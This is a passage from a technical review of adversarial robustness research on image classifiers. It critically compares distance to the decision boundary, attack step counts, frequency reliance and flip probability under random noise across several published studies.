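Boundary error is defined by distance to the decision boundary, so its link with robust (worst-case) error follows partly from the definition. A class with a higher boundary error must also have a higher robust error unless its standard error is lower. The empirical findings are which classes have higher boundary error, how large the differences are, and whether they recur in other networks.

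Recent work suggests that these gaps between classes often recur across models. *GF-Score* (2026) compares classes by certified robustness, which is based on a mathematical guarantee rather than on whether an attack succeeds. Cats were the least robust class in 13 of 17 CIFAR-10 models, and automobiles were the most robust in 10. In all five ImageNet models, cattails were the most robust class, while viaducts were the least robust in three. This supports Nanda and colleagues' view that the data contribute to the gaps, although the exceptions show that the model matters too.

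But comparing class averages cannot show whether inputs at the same distance are equally vulnerable. Suppose every input in class A is at distance 1 and every input in class B is at distance 1.2. In each class, half the inputs never flip under random noise. The other half flip in 8% of draws in A and 4% in B. The class averages are then 4% and 2%, so the nearer class is more fragile on average, as expected. Yet inputs in the same class differ in vulnerability despite being at the same distance, and the half of B that flips is more fragile than the half of A that never does.

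*Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) raises a related problem in dataset distillation, which replaces a large training set with a small artificial one. One way to seek robustness is to match, within each class, the network's average representation of clean examples to its average representation of adversarially perturbed ones. The paper argues that this can make the representations less sensitive to perturbations on average, but that it does not explicitly push examples away from the rival classes nearest the boundary. The paper therefore proposes an objective that treats examples individually.

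Some studies compare how noise affects different groups but don't measure distance to the boundary. In the doctoral thesis proposal *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas*, Dooley (2022) reports tests of commercial face detection systems on photographs with noise and other simulated corruptions. The systems made more errors on people who were older, darker-skinned, masculine-presenting or dimly lit.

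The proposal also draws on work by Nanda and colleagues, who found that faces labelled black lay closer to the boundary. The two results are consistent, but they come from different systems doing different tasks. Testing whether distance explains the errors under noise would require measuring both on the same photographs with the same network.

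## The experiment that found unequal vulnerability at similar distance

Nayak and colleagues compared individual images instead of class averages. They found that images at similar distances from the decision boundary needed different numbers of attack steps, and concluded that distance alone does not determine vulnerability. They proposed combining distance with a measure of how much the network relies on fine detail.

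### Distance against attack steps

Nayak and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. Following a method from Nanda and colleagues, they estimated each image's distance from the boundary by attacking it until the network's predicted label changed, then measuring the L2 length of the perturbation. They also counted the steps each attack took. They plotted the results for DeepFool and PGD in separate scatter plots, with one point per image.

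In both plots, images at about the same distance needed different numbers of PGD steps. Nayak and colleagues call the correlation between distance and steps low but give no coefficient, so it could be anywhere from zero to moderate. They also don't report PGD's step size or the largest perturbation they allowed, both of which affect the step count and the measured distance.

They reason that an image is less vulnerable if an attack needs more steps to switch its label. Since images at the same distance from the boundary need different numbers of steps, these images must differ in vulnerability. One sentence mistakenly describes images that are far from the boundary but need few steps as "less vulnerable", when by the paper's definition they are more vulnerable. The rest of the argument makes the intended meaning clear, so the slip doesn't affect the results.

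The argument works only if step counts measure vulnerability. Images at exactly the same L2 distance cannot differ in worst-case robustness, and the plots don't show flip probability. The measured distances were also upper bounds, so some images that seemed equally far from the boundary may not have been. The plots show that an attack can take more steps on one image than on another even when it ends up equally far from both. The difference could come from the images or from the attack.

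### Why the step counts vary

Nayak and colleagues say vulnerability differs at similar distances because attacks follow curved paths. Suppose an attack moves 0.1 per step. On one image it goes straight to a boundary point 1.0 away, which takes 10 steps. On another it moves 0.6 in one direction and then 0.8 at right angles to it. It also ends 1.0 from where it started, but takes 14 steps. Nayak and colleagues say distance would be a good measure of vulnerability if the paths were straight, but they consider straight paths unlikely in a deep network.

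This explains how images at equal distances can have unequal counts, but the second image is no safer, because a perturbation of length 1.0 switches the label of either one. The second image may even be more vulnerable in the worst case, since an attack that took an indirect route could easily have missed a nearer part of the boundary.

DeepFool's step count has little to do with distance. The attack needs only one step on a linear classifier at any distance, so the count mostly reflects how nonlinear the scores are along the attack's path. *DeepFool* reports that the attack typically needed fewer than three steps on the networks of its time. If most images need one or two steps, the count can hardly distinguish between them, even if their distances vary widely.

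Replacing the seed machine's score gap with the cube of that gap shows how misleading the number of DeepFool steps can be. The cube has the same sign as the gap and is zero in the same places, so the boundary doesn't move, and every seed keeps its label, boundary distance and flip probability. But one DeepFool step used to cover the whole distance to the boundary. Each step now covers only a third of the remaining distance, so ten steps cover about 98% of the original distance. The higher step count makes every seed look much harder to attack, although exactly the same perturbations switch its label. The number of PGD steps doesn't change, because PGD uses only the sign of each slope.

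PGD has a different problem, because its step size can make distances look more alike than they are. For an image with 3,072 colour values, a first step of 2/255 per value has an L2 length of about 0.43. Two images at true distances of 0.1 and 0.3 could both change class at that step, and both would have a measured distance of about 0.43.

A limit on the perturbation's size has a similar effect at the other end of the scale. If PGD can change each value by at most 8/255, no perturbation can be longer than about 1.74. After a few steps, many values may have reached their limit, and further steps mainly change which values go up and which go down. An image that switches at step 10 and another that switches at step 40 could then have perturbations of nearly the same length. On a scatter plot, they would look equally distant but differ fourfold in vulnerability. Nayak and colleagues describe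 their perturbations as limited in size, but without the settings we cannot tell how much of the scatter arose this way.

### Steps as an estimate of distance

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* estimates an image's distance to the boundary by multiplying the number of PGD steps by the step size. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) also counts PGD steps to test whether an image is close to the boundary of a wrong label. If the step count is a rough estimate of distance, the scatter in counts among images at similar distances may instead show that the estimate is poor.

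Wang and colleagues argue for this reading, saying that the step count depends on the route the attack takes and can have only a few values. When the attack was limited to 10 steps, the images that reached the limit looked the safest, but some were easy to attack in other ways. A network trained on images weighted by step count did better than ordinary adversarial training against a 100-step PGD attack, but much worse against the Carlini-Wagner attack. Wang and colleagues blame the step counts for giving fragile images too little weight. A measure of general vulnerability should have helped against both attacks, though the weighting formula could also be at fault.

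Researchers who study which individual images are easy to attack have often avoided step counts. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, call an image attackable if the smallest perturbation that switches its label is below one threshold, and robust if it is above a second, larger threshold. Their definition doesn't depend on the attack, although in practice they need one to estimate the smallest perturbation. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) credits Zeng and colleagues with a 2020 definition in which an image's vulnerability is its distance from the boundary. Under either definition, Nayak and colleagues' conclusion that images at similar distances can differ in vulnerability would contradict itself.

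The number of steps matters to an attacker with limited computation, because an image that takes 400 steps requires more computation to attack than one that takes 10, even if the final perturbations are equally long. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, define an image's attack difficulty as the average effort needed to attack it over a range of attacks, so the measure depends less on any one algorithm. They add that if difficulty is partly a property of the image, the same images should tend to be difficult for different attacks. Nayak and colleagues report that the scatter appeared with both DeepFool and PGD, but not whether the same images needed many steps with both.

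### A contrary result on person detectors

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of the scatter plots. The closest later experiment is by Xu, Wang and Lu, who studied a network that detects people in street scenes rather than one that labels whole images. The network detects a person when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and an attack succeeds if it makes the network miss at least one person it had detected before. The boundary is therefore the set of images for which the confidence for a person equals the threshold.

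They estimated the distance to this boundary before running any attack. Let g be the logarithm of the confidence minus the logarithm of the threshold, b the slope of g in its steepest direction, and c the rate at which that slope changes along the same direction. The estimated distance is

d ≈ 2g / (b + √(b² − 2cg))

If the slope is constant, c is zero and the formula reduces to the first-order estimate, g/b. The earlier one-feature example had a gap of x² − 1 and an input of x = 3, so g is 8, b is 6 and c is 2. The formula gives 16/(6 + 2) = 2, which is the true distance, while DeepFool's first step was 1.33. The formula is exact in this example because the gap is quadratic. For a neural network, it is an approximation and covers only one direction.

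For each image, they took the smallest estimate among the people in it and compared it with the first step at which an attack succeeded. With PGD, the rank correlation was 0.975 on one collection of street scenes and 0.922 on another. With TOG, an attack designed for object detectors, it was 0.607 and 0.701. Images that were difficult to attack with one method also tended to be difficult with the other. Of the fifth of images that needed the most PGD steps, 71% in the first collection and 80% in the second were also among the fifth that needed the most TOG steps, compared with 20% expected by chance.

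So distance predicted step counts very well for one attack and moderately well for the other, even though both used the same images and network. The PGD settings probably helped, because the steps were small enough for their count to approximate the distance travelled. The step size was 0.005 and the perturbation limit was 2.0, so an attack moving in a straight line would need 400 steps of that length to reach the limit.

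This weakens the case for a generally low correlation between distance and steps, but it doesn't refute Nayak and colleagues. Detectors may behave differently from classifiers. The distances and step counts also varied by factors of a hundred or more, and over such a wide range the rank correlation can be almost perfect even if images at nearly equal distances have noticeably different step counts.

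### Flipping frequency

Nayak and colleagues' second factor is how much the network relies on fine detail to label an image. The discrete cosine transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and colour, while high frequencies carry edges and textures. Earlier studies had found that networks use high-frequency content that people mostly ignore, and that many attacks mainly alter this content. Nayak and colleagues therefore expected images to be more vulnerable if the network depended on high frequencies to label them.

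To measure this dependence, they remove the highest band of frequencies, then the next highest, and so on until the network's label changes. If the label stays the same with all bands up to 12 but changes with only those up to 11, the flipping frequency is 12. A high flipping frequency means that the network needs fine detail to keep its label.

Removing high frequencies is roughly the same as blurring, so the flipping frequency is itself a robustness test that measures how much an image can be blurred before its label changes. Boundary distance is the length of the shortest path to the boundary, and blurring usually follows a much longer one. It's unsurprising that the flipping frequency contains information that distance lacks, whether or not attacks concentrate on high frequencies.

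To support the frequency account, Nayak and colleagues compare classes 1 and 3 of CIFAR-10 in an adversarially trained ResNet-18. In the dataset's usual numbering, these are cars and cats, which were also the extremes in the study by Xu, Liu and colleagues.

| Class | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD | Average band needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1, least vulnerable | 92.5% | 64.8% | 1.06 |
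| Class 3, most vulnerable | 48.3% | 16.4% | 9.44 |

The last column shows the lowest band needed, on average, for the network to give an image the same label as the original, rather than a flipping frequency. Nayak and colleagues began with only the highest band, number 32, and added lower ones until the labels matched. Cats needed the bands from 32 down to about 9, while cars needed those down to about 1. The network could often give a cat photograph its usual label without any of the broad areas of light and colour, but it rarely could for a car.

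Nayak and colleagues conclude that the network relies on high frequencies for cats and on low frequencies for cars. But the test shows only that high frequencies are sufficient for many cats, not that they are necessary. A cat photograph might also keep its label when only the low frequencies remain. Another possibility is that the network tends to label mostly grey pictures with faint edges "cat". Images without their low frequencies look like this, so cat photographs would regain their usual label early, whatever features the network normally uses.

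Even if the frequency difference is real, two classes are too few to link it to vulnerability. The network mislabelled more than half of the cat images before any attack, so cats also differ from cars in how hard they are to classify. Measuring the correlation across all ten classes, or better still across images within one class, would have been more informative.

### Combining the two factors

The combined score puts both measurements on a scale from 0 to 1. Nayak and colleagues subtract the smallest distance in the dataset from each image's distance and divide by the range, so the nearest image gets 0 and the farthest gets 1. They do the same for flipping frequency and then reverse it, so that 1 means the least dependence on fine detail. If D and F are the two results, the combined score is their harmonic mean:

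T = 2DF / (D + F)

A tiny constant in the denominator keeps it from being zero. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers, so an image scores well only if it is both far from the boundary and tolerant of blurring. For example, an image with D = 0.8 and F = 0.2 scores 0.32, although the ordinary average is 0.5.

The scaling makes the score sensitive to outliers. If one image is at distance 5 and the rest are between 0.1 and 0.5, then D is below 0.09 for all but the outlier. Only the outlier can score above 0.17, and the score mostly reflects distance unless an image has a very low F. Using distance ranks instead of raw distances would have avoided this.

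### Choosing training images by score

Nayak and colleagues tested the score in two applications. One was knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network is trained to imitate a larger "teacher". They trained the student on only a few images per class, chosen in one of three ways: at random, by closeness to the teacher's boundary, or by highest combined score. The teacher was an adversarially trained ResNet-18, and the student was a MobileNet-V2. The table shows the student's accuracy with one setting of the training procedure.

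| Images per class | Random | Closest to the boundary | Highest combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27.1% | 24.2% | 41.6% |
| 120 | 37.5% | 24.3% | 44.6% |
| 150 | 46.1% | 22.9% | 50.4% |

The combined score did best in every comparison, including those with a second setting. But the comparison with distance is unfair, because the combined score favours images far from the boundary, while the distance method chose the nearest. The nearest images did worse than random ones, which suggests that they are bad training material for such small sets. Choosing the farthest images might have worked as well as the combined score. Nayak and colleagues didn't try it, so their results don't show that flipping frequency added anything.

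The accuracies also seem to vary a good deal by chance, and Nayak and colleagues give no error bars. With the second setting, random selection gave 25.4% for 100 images per class, 23.0% for 120 and 41.6% for 150. More images should not make the student worse, so a difference of a few points may mean little.

### Flagging likely mistakes

The other application was a system that passes doubtful images to a person. It uses k-means, a standard method for grouping similar values, to divide images into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, then flags the low-scoring group. Nayak and colleagues report the share of flagged images that the network had mislabelled. They call this flagging accuracy, though the usual name is precision. They calculated it using distance alone, flipping frequency alone and the combined score.

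| Network | Attack used to estimate distance | Distance | Flipping frequency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | PGD | 23.5% | 29.8% | 35.2% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | DeepFool | 32.7% | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 8.6% | 11.7% | 12.4% |
| ResNet-18 | DeepFool | 11.5% | 11.7% | 13.9% |
| VGG-11 | PGD | 10.2% | 14.3% | 17.6% |
| VGG-11 | DeepFool | 12.2% | 14.3% | 14.6% |

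The combined score had higher precision than distance in all six comparisons, by 2.4 to 11.7 percentage points. This is the strongest part of Nayak and colleagues' case because it doesn't depend on attack steps. Flipping frequency alone also beat distance in five of the six. The blurring test therefore provided information about the network's mistakes that distance from the boundary did not.

Some of the improvement may come from poor estimates of distance. Replacing PGD with DeepFool raised the precision of distance from 23.5% to 32.7% in the adversarially trained network, and by 2 to 3 points in the other two. Adding flipping frequency to the DeepFool distances brought only another 2.4 to 3.5 points. A better estimate of distance might have reduced this gain further.

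The cutoffs could also matter, because K-means chooses a different one for each score, and a score that flags fewer images can have higher precision without ranking them any better. Nayak and colleagues report that the combined score flagged nearly 77% of the network's mistakes on average, about 10% more than distance did. If both figures are right, a stricter cutoff can't explain the whole advantage, since flagging fewer images would normally miss more mistakes. But the paper doesn't break the 77% down by network or report how many images each method flagged.

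Precision also means little without the network's overall error rate, because flagging images at random would give a precision equal to that rate. The paper doesn't report the error rate for the networks in the table, but it can be worked out for the students. With 100 images per class, the student trained on random images was wrong on 73% to 75% of all images, depending on the setting. It was wrong on 74.0% of the images flagged by distance and 75.8% of those flagged by the combined score. The student trained on the images nearest the boundary was wrong on 76% to 77% of all images, compared with 73.4% of those flagged by distance and 75.9% of those flagged by the combined score. If these figures come from the same test images, neither method did much better on the students than flagging at random.

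The system was also designed to catch ordinary mistakes, which differ from vulnerability to noise. A network can confidently label a dog as a cat. That label is wrong, but the image is far from the boundary, so noise will rarely change its label. Another image can be labeled correctly but be so close to the boundary that a slight disturbance changes its label. The combined score's higher precision is therefore evidence that distance is an incomplete guide to ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't show whether images at equal distances differ in how often random noise changes their labels.

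## Experiments that add random noise to individual inputs

The direct way to measure an input's flip probability, which is how often noise changes its label, is to add noise to the input many times and count the changes. Researchers ran several such experiments between 2019 and 2024, on networks that are now dated. Two groups also estimated each input's distance from the boundary. One emphasised that ranking inputs by distance gives a different order from ranking them by flip probability, while the other emphasised the opposite finding, that the distances were about what a flat boundary would produce.

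### Flowers, radar signals and fog

Scher and Trügler tested their argument about counterfactuals on three trained classifiers. The simplest was a random forest that separated two kinds of iris by measurements of the flowers. It took a vote among ten decision trees, each at most three questions deep. The second was a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units, which sorted radar signals from the Ionosphere dataset into two classes using 32 numbers per signal.

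For each test input, researchers drew 10,000 Gaussian errors and counted how often adding one changed the label. They also searched for the nearest input with a different label and recorded its distance from the test input. They then repeated the counts at many noise levels.

On both datasets, distance and flip probability ranked the inputs in partly different orders. The correlation between distance and robustness peaked at one noise level. Scher and Trügler plot this correlation but don't state the values. They point out that the noise level in an application is unlikely to match the peak, because the peak's location depends on the classifier, while the amount of noise depends on the application.

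Some of this rise and fall would happen even if distance ranked the inputs perfectly. At low noise, inputs 5 and 10 standard deviations from the boundary almost never flip, so the extra distance makes no visible difference and the correlation drops. At high noise, most noisy copies land far from the original input, so their labels depend on distant parts of the boundary, which may have little to do with the nearest point.

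The change in order is better evidence, because low noise alone can't cause it. Scher and Trügler repeated the sampling 20 times, and the results of any two runs had a correlation above 0.999, so sampling error probably doesn't explain the change among inputs that flip fairly often. But 10,000 draws can't reliably rank inputs that flip less than once in 10,000, which with a flat boundary means all inputs more than 3.7 standard deviations from it. Errors in the distances could also have changed the order. The search method they used for the irises had trouble converging on the radar signals, so they switched to another.

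The iris result probably doesn't carry over to neural networks. A random forest's boundary has right-angled corners, like the earlier two-step decision tree's, and distance predicts flip probability poorly near such corners. The test set was also small, with at most 50 flowers.

Scher and Trügler then replaced the independent noise with randomly correlated noise of the same total variance. The flip probabilities hardly changed for the radar signals but changed noticeably for the irises. The number of features may explain the difference. For a random covariance matrix of the kind they used, the variance of the noise in a given direction typically differs from its average by about 58% with four features, as in the iris data, but by only 25% with 32. The correlations produced by a drifting sensor follow a pattern, however, so adding features may not make the variance more similar across directions.

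Scher and Trügler tested the third classifier, another two-layer network, with more realistic noise. It used ten weather variables to predict whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria was above or below 10 km. The inputs came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that provides a best estimate and ten alternative versions for each hour. They used the spread of the ten versions to model the noise separately for each hour, including the correlations between variables.

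For many hours the prediction almost never changed, and it never changed in more than half of the draws for any hour. A nearly flat boundary would produce this result, because Gaussian noise centred on the input can flip the label at most half the time when there is a single flat boundary. The result therefore suggests that the boundary didn't curve tightly around any of the inputs, whereas Scher and Trügler say that distance could not have revealed it.

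Scher and Trügler compared these flip probabilities with distances from DeepFool and again found that the two measures differed. Here both the noise and the boundary varied from hour to hour, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the disagreement. Dividing each distance by the strength of that hour's noise in the same direction would have helped to separate the two effects. Another weakness is that, if they calculated the covariance in the usual way, their noise was exactly zero in at least one direction, because there were ten variables and ten versions of the weather can vary around their average in at most nine independent directions.

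### Predicting distance from errors in noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, provide the main evidence in favour of distance. They ran the flat-boundary formula backwards. If a share μ of an image's noisy copies get the wrong label when the noise has standard deviation s, a flat boundary must lie at distance

d = −s · Φ⁻¹(μ)

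With s = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error should be 0.23 away. Ford and colleagues count wrong labels rather than changed labels, but the two are the same for an image that the network labels correctly before noise is added.

For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. They tested five networks. Three classified CIFAR-10 images, one with ordinary training, one trained on noisy images and one trained adversarially. The other two classified ImageNet photographs, one with ordinary training and one trained on noisy images.

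Most of the results lay close to the line expected for a flat boundary. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial perturbations are unsurprising, because a network that makes some errors in random noise should have errors about this close to the original image. On this account, the perturbations can be this small without the boundary having an unusual shape.

This is good evidence for the overall trend but weaker evidence about single images. Each point on the plot shows the medians for 50 images, and a median of 50 typically varies less than a fifth as much as the individual values. The plot's bars show some of the spread, but they cover only the middle half of each group. PGD could also make changes of length 1 at most, so the plot can't show whether the formula holds for images farther from the boundary than that.

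The adversarially trained network departed most from the line, with boundaries farther away than the formula predicted. Adversarial training had more effect on distance, and training on noisy images had more effect on how much noise the network tolerated. If the boundary were flat, the ratio of the two quantities would be fixed, so no training method could improve one more than the other. The difference suggests that the training methods changed the boundary's shape as well as its distance, unless PGD overestimated the distances more for the adversarially trained network.

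Ford and colleagues also give figures for a few individual cases. The predictions below come from applying their formula to the error rates they report.

| Case | Noise per feature | Error rate | Distance predicted | Distance found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, errors labelled "frog" | 0.04 | 0.21% | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10, all errors | 0.05 | 1.7% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| ImageNet panda, errors labelled "miniature poodle" | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.19 |

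Ford and colleagues report a prediction of 0.081 for the first case. The formula gives that value for an error rate of 2.1%, so either the prediction or the error rate printed in the paper is probably a misprint.

PGD's distances are upper bounds, so in the first two cases, where the distance was longer than predicted, the attack may have missed a nearer error. In the panda's case the distance was shorter than predicted, which a missed error can't explain. The poodle region was closer than a flat boundary with the same error rate would be.

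When Ford and colleagues let the attack aim for any wrong label, it changed the panda's label to "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024. A flat boundary that close would change the label of 38% of the noisy copies. They don't report how many copies were labeled "indri". If far fewer than 38% were, the indri region must be narrow where it approaches the image.

A handwritten-digit classifier adversarially trained against small changes to every pixel clearly broke the pattern. With Gaussian noise of 0.3 per pixel, it labelled 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. With scattered black specks, it labelled 27.5% correctly, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a trick the network had apparently learned, treating each pixel as either fully black or fully white. A small change to a pixel then has no effect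 unless it crosses the threshold. This protects against small changes to every pixel, but not against large changes to some of them.

### From noisy copies to the nearest error

Ford and colleagues supported their argument with the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that holds for a boundary of any shape. If the network mislabels a share μ of noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −s · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This is the same expression as before. A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly, so any other shape with the same error rate puts errors at least as close to the typical noisy copy.

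The theorem shows that even rare errors can be close to most noisy images. If 1% of noisy copies are errors at s = 0.1, half of the copies need a further change of at most 0.23 to become errors too.

Ford and colleagues measured how close real networks came to the limit. They took 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran PGD for 200 steps on each copy and recorded the median distance. All five networks were close to the limit, but PGD may have overestimated the distances, in which case the true medians are farther below the limit than the measured ones. The plot of these results has a separate point for each image, unlike the earlier plot.

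The theorem also concerns the distance from the noisy copies to the boundary, so it puts no limit on the original image's distance. In the earlier example of an input at the centre of a 100-dimensional sphere, nearly every noisy copy is already an error, but the input is one unit from the boundary.

Ford and colleagues also looked at how errors are distributed across images. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with noise of 0.1 and tested it at the same noise level. About 40% of test images were misclassified in at least 0.1% of noise draws, so the errors weren't confined to a few difficult images. Networks trained and tested at noise levels of 0.075 and 0.15 misclassified 9.6% and 22.5% of noisy images, respectively. If the error rate at 0.1 was between those figures, the 60% of images with individual error rates below 0.1% contributed almost nothing to it.

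Differences in distance could produce this wide spread. With a flat boundary and noise of 0.1, the error rate is 0.1% for an image at distance 0.31 and 16% for one at distance 0.1. The distribution therefore shows that noise harms some images much more than others, but not whether this is true of images at the same distance.

### Average-case robustness

Han and colleagues wanted flip probabilities for whole datasets without drawing thousands of noisy copies of every image. They define average-case robustness as the share of noisy copies that keep the original label, which is one minus the flip probability.

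The error of a flip probability estimated by simple counting depends on the number of draws, not the number of features, as Han and colleagues note. If the flip probability is 1%, then 10,000 draws estimate it with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, whether the input has 32 features or 3,072. Scher and Trügler were therefore too pessimistic when they warned that counting would fail with many features because exploring the surroundings of an input would take a huge number of draws. Counting becomes impractical only when flips are very rare.

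Counting flips can still be slow. With 10,000 noise draws for each of 50 CIFAR-10 images, it took an hour and 41 minutes on an ordinary processor. The same job took 35 seconds on a graphics processor that handled the noisy copies in batches. At that speed, the whole CIFAR-10 test set would take about two hours.

Their two faster methods both replace the real boundaries with flat ones, as described earlier, but choose the flat boundaries differently. The "Taylor" estimator uses the score gap and its slope at the original input. With only one rival label, this is the same as putting the first-order estimate of distance into the flat-boundary formula. The estimator's accuracy therefore indirectly tests whether distance can predict flips.

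The other method, the MMSE estimator, averages the gap and the slope over several noisy copies of the input (five are usually enough). This gives the linear function with the smallest mean squared error across the region the noise reaches.

The earlier one-feature example, with a score gap of x² − 1 and an input of x = 3, shows how the Taylor and MMSE estimates differ. With noise of standard deviation 1, the true flip probability is 2.3%. At the input, the gap is 8 and the slope is 6, so the Taylor estimate is Φ(−8/6), or 9.1%. Averaging over the noise raises the gap to 9 and leaves the slope at 6, so the MMSE estimate is Φ(−9/6), or 6.7%, which is still too high but closer to the true probability.

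Han and colleagues compared both estimators with counts from 10,000 draws of noise, using linear classifiers and several kinds of neural network. The MMSE estimator was the most accurate, and the Taylor estimator was close behind. Both worked over a wider range of noise in networks trained to respond less steeply to their inputs. They attribute this to these networks' scores being closer to linear around each image.

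Good accuracy at low noise is weak evidence that a method works, because when nearly every input keeps its label, any method that always predicts a robustness near 100% will have a small error. In the one-feature example, halving the noise lowers the true flip probability to 0.003% and the Taylor estimate to 0.4%. The estimate is within half a percentage point of the truth, but it's about 120 times too high. Han and colleagues notice the same problem with a third method, which appeared accurate at low noise only because it gave most images a high value.

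That third method was softmax probability, a standard measure of a network's confidence. Softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the confidence is the top label's number. It depends on the gaps between scores, but not on how steeply those gaps change or on the angles between the boundaries. Han and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers, it matches a simplified form of their estimator if the gaps between the predicted label and all its rivals have the same slope. Real networks rarely meet this condition. Confidence and average-case robustness were not strongly correlated in an ordinary ResNet-18, and were still only mildly correlated in their more robust networks.

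They also tried to show that their measure identifies vulnerable images better than confidence does. For each class, they took the 25 images with the highest average-case robustness and the 25 with the lowest, and trained a small network to tell the two groups apart. They did the same with softmax confidence.

| Dataset | Groups chosen by average-case robustness | Groups chosen by confidence |
|---|---|---|
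| CIFAR-10 | 92% | 58% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74% | 55% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the images that tolerate noise have something visible in common. Han and colleagues observe that they tend to be bright, with an object that stands out from its background, while vulnerable images have neutral colours and little contrast. However, the test measures how easily a network can recognise each group, not how well confidence predicts flips, which the correlations measure more directly. The CIFAR-10 test also used only about 50 images.

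Average-case robustness also differed between classes. In the ordinary ResNet-18, frogs kept their label more often than airplanes. Frogs may lie farther from the boundary, but the network might also tend to label noisy pictures "frog", as the network in one of Ford and colleagues' examples did. Frogs would then keep their label even if they were near the boundary. Han and colleagues describe images with low average-case robustness as close to the boundary, but they didn't measure the distances separately, so their experiments can't distinguish these explanations.

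### Persistence

At any fixed noise level, many inputs practically never flip, which makes flip probability an awkward way to rank inputs. In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) instead fix the probability and vary the noise. They call an input (γ, σ)-stable if at least a share γ of its noisy copies keep its label when the noise has standard deviation σ. The input's γ-persistence is the largest σ for which it is stable at every lower noise level.

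They usually set γ to 0.7, so the persistence is the lowest noise level at which 30% of copies change label. They find it by binary search between a noise level that is too low and one that is too high. Ford and colleagues' noise level for a 1% error rate is the same kind of measurement with γ at 0.99.

If the decision boundary is a single flat surface, an input's 0.7-persistence is 1.9 times its distance to the boundary, so the two measures rank inputs identically. The rankings can differ when the boundary has another shape. For example, a thin spike in the boundary that ends very close to an input brings the input's distance near zero but hardly affects its persistence.

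Bell and colleagues mainly compared natural images with adversarial ones, which an attack had altered until the label changed. Among goldfinch photographs, natural images had about three times the average persistence of adversarial ones in AlexNet and about 13 times in VGG16, both of which were old networks by 2024.

An adversarial image is often just across the boundary, so it should have low persistence even if the boundary is flat. To learn more about the boundary's shape, Bell and colleagues measured persistence at points along the straight line from one goldfinch photograph to an adversarial version that VGG16 labelled "indigo bunting", another bird.

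Bell and colleagues found that persistence dropped sharply around the boundary crossing. If the boundary were flat, persistence would fall steadily to zero at the crossing and then rise at the same rate on the other side. Instead, the goldfinch label remained stable almost up to the boundary, and the bunting label was unstable just past it. Two images at equal distances on opposite sides of the boundary would therefore differ greatly in how often noise changes their labels. This directly supports the claim that distance alone doesn't determine vulnerability to random noise, though the plot covers only one pair of images.

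Bell and colleagues take the drop as a sign that adversarial images lie inside cones or sharply curved regions. A gentle bend in the boundary could also cause it, because the images have so many dimensions. Suppose an image with 150,528 colour values, the usual input size for VGG16, lies on a boundary that bends equally in every direction around the other label's region. If the radius of the bend is about 370 times the length of the noise, 70% of the image's noisy copies will get the natural label. A bend this gentle wouldn't be visible in Ford and colleagues' two-dimensional slices, where the boundary looked straight near the image.

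The difference between natural and adversarial images even reversed in some small networks. Bell and colleagues trained several networks on handwritten digits, and the results below are from a few of them.

| Network | Average persistence, natural | Average persistence, adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, light regularisation | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| One layer, heavy regularisation | 1.92 | 12.22 |
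| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional, 64 channels | 0.81 | 0.09 |

Regularisation here is a penalty that keeps the network's weights small. Bell and colleagues explain that, in the one-layer networks, the attack had to change the images so much that the altered images were often more stable than natural ones. The attack had apparently pushed them well past the boundary. That explanation relies on distance, because noise can't easily change the label of an image far inside the new label's region. It also means the size of these perturbations is a poor estimate of how far the original images were from the boundary, so the table can't show how closely persistence follows distance.

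### A strong trend with a wide spread

Ford and colleagues' results and Scher and Trügler's can both be right, though they seem to conflict, partly because the two groups compared different quantities. Ford and colleagues compared two lengths: the distance to an error and the noise level that causes 1% errors. Scher and Trügler compared a length with a probability. In the flat-boundary formula, probability changes so steeply with distance that a small disagreement between the lengths becomes a large disagreement between the probabilities.

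In the three cases where Ford and colleagues give both figures, the distance predicted by the flat formula was between 0.7 and 1.3 times the distance that PGD found. Suppose that images in general vary this much, so that an image at distance 0.5 behaves as if a flat boundary were between 0.35 and 0.65 away. With noise of 0.2, its flip probability could be anywhere from 4% to 0.06%. Images at the same distance could therefore lie fairly close to the line on a plot of lengths, even though their flip probabilities differed by a factor of about 70.

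The range of distances in the dataset also matters, as it did for the person detectors. Suppose the distances cover a tenfold range, and that both they and the factor of 0.7 to 1.3 are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, independently of each other. The correlation between the logarithms of distance and noise tolerance is then about 0.97, but it's only about 0.15 among images whose distances are within 10% of each other. Distance would predict very well which images in the whole dataset are fragile, but it would be almost no help in telling which of two images at about the same distance is more fragile.

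These figures depend on three examples, two of which may have errors in their measured distances. A better estimate of the spread would need images grouped by carefully measured distance, with flips counted in each group. Ford and colleagues had a distance and a noise tolerance for every image but reported medians and quartiles. Scher and Trügler plotted individual inputs but summarised the relationship with one correlation across all distances.

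## Measurements of the boundary in different directions and frequencies

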